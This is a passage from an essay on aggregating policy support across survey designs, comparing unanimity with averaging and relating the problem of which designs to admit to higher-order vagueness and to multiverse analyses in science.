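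The company could instead require a majority in all but one of the designs. But then anyone who wants to block the policy could add a near-duplicate of the dissenting design, so the result would again depend on how many designs are listed. The half-to-double limits also depend on the list, as explained earlier. Requiring a majority in every design avoids this problem only by giving each admitted design a veto.

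The choice of which designs to admit therefore matters more under unanimity than it does for an average. If the ninth design gets 1% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, average support for deciding in advance falls only from 64.25% to 63.7%. Under unanimity, admitting the same design reverses the verdict. Supervaluationists face a similar difficulty, called higher-order vagueness, because it can be unclear which ways of making a word precise are acceptable. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* sets the issue aside for brevity but refers to an account of how the theory can accommodate it. The company has to address the issue because someone must decide which designs to list.

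Scientists also dispute which analyses belong on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe a team that ran a specification curve on data about adolescents and digital technology and found only a small association with well-being. Critics rejected some of the team's choices, ran their own curve on the same data and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and their well-being. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can still add or leave out analyses selectively, and proposes crowdsourcing to make the selection more objective. A company could invite outsiders to propose designs, but it would still need admission rules to keep out a moderator who campaigns for one side.

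The choice of which borderline designs to include matters less when the margin is large. Every design on the list produces a majority in favor of deciding in advance. To overturn that result, a critic would have to find a design in which approval is at least ten percentage points lower than in any design on the list, and show that the design is fair. The company can publish this margin and invite critics to look for such a design. It can't do the same for waiting, because the designs on its list already produce majorities on both sides.
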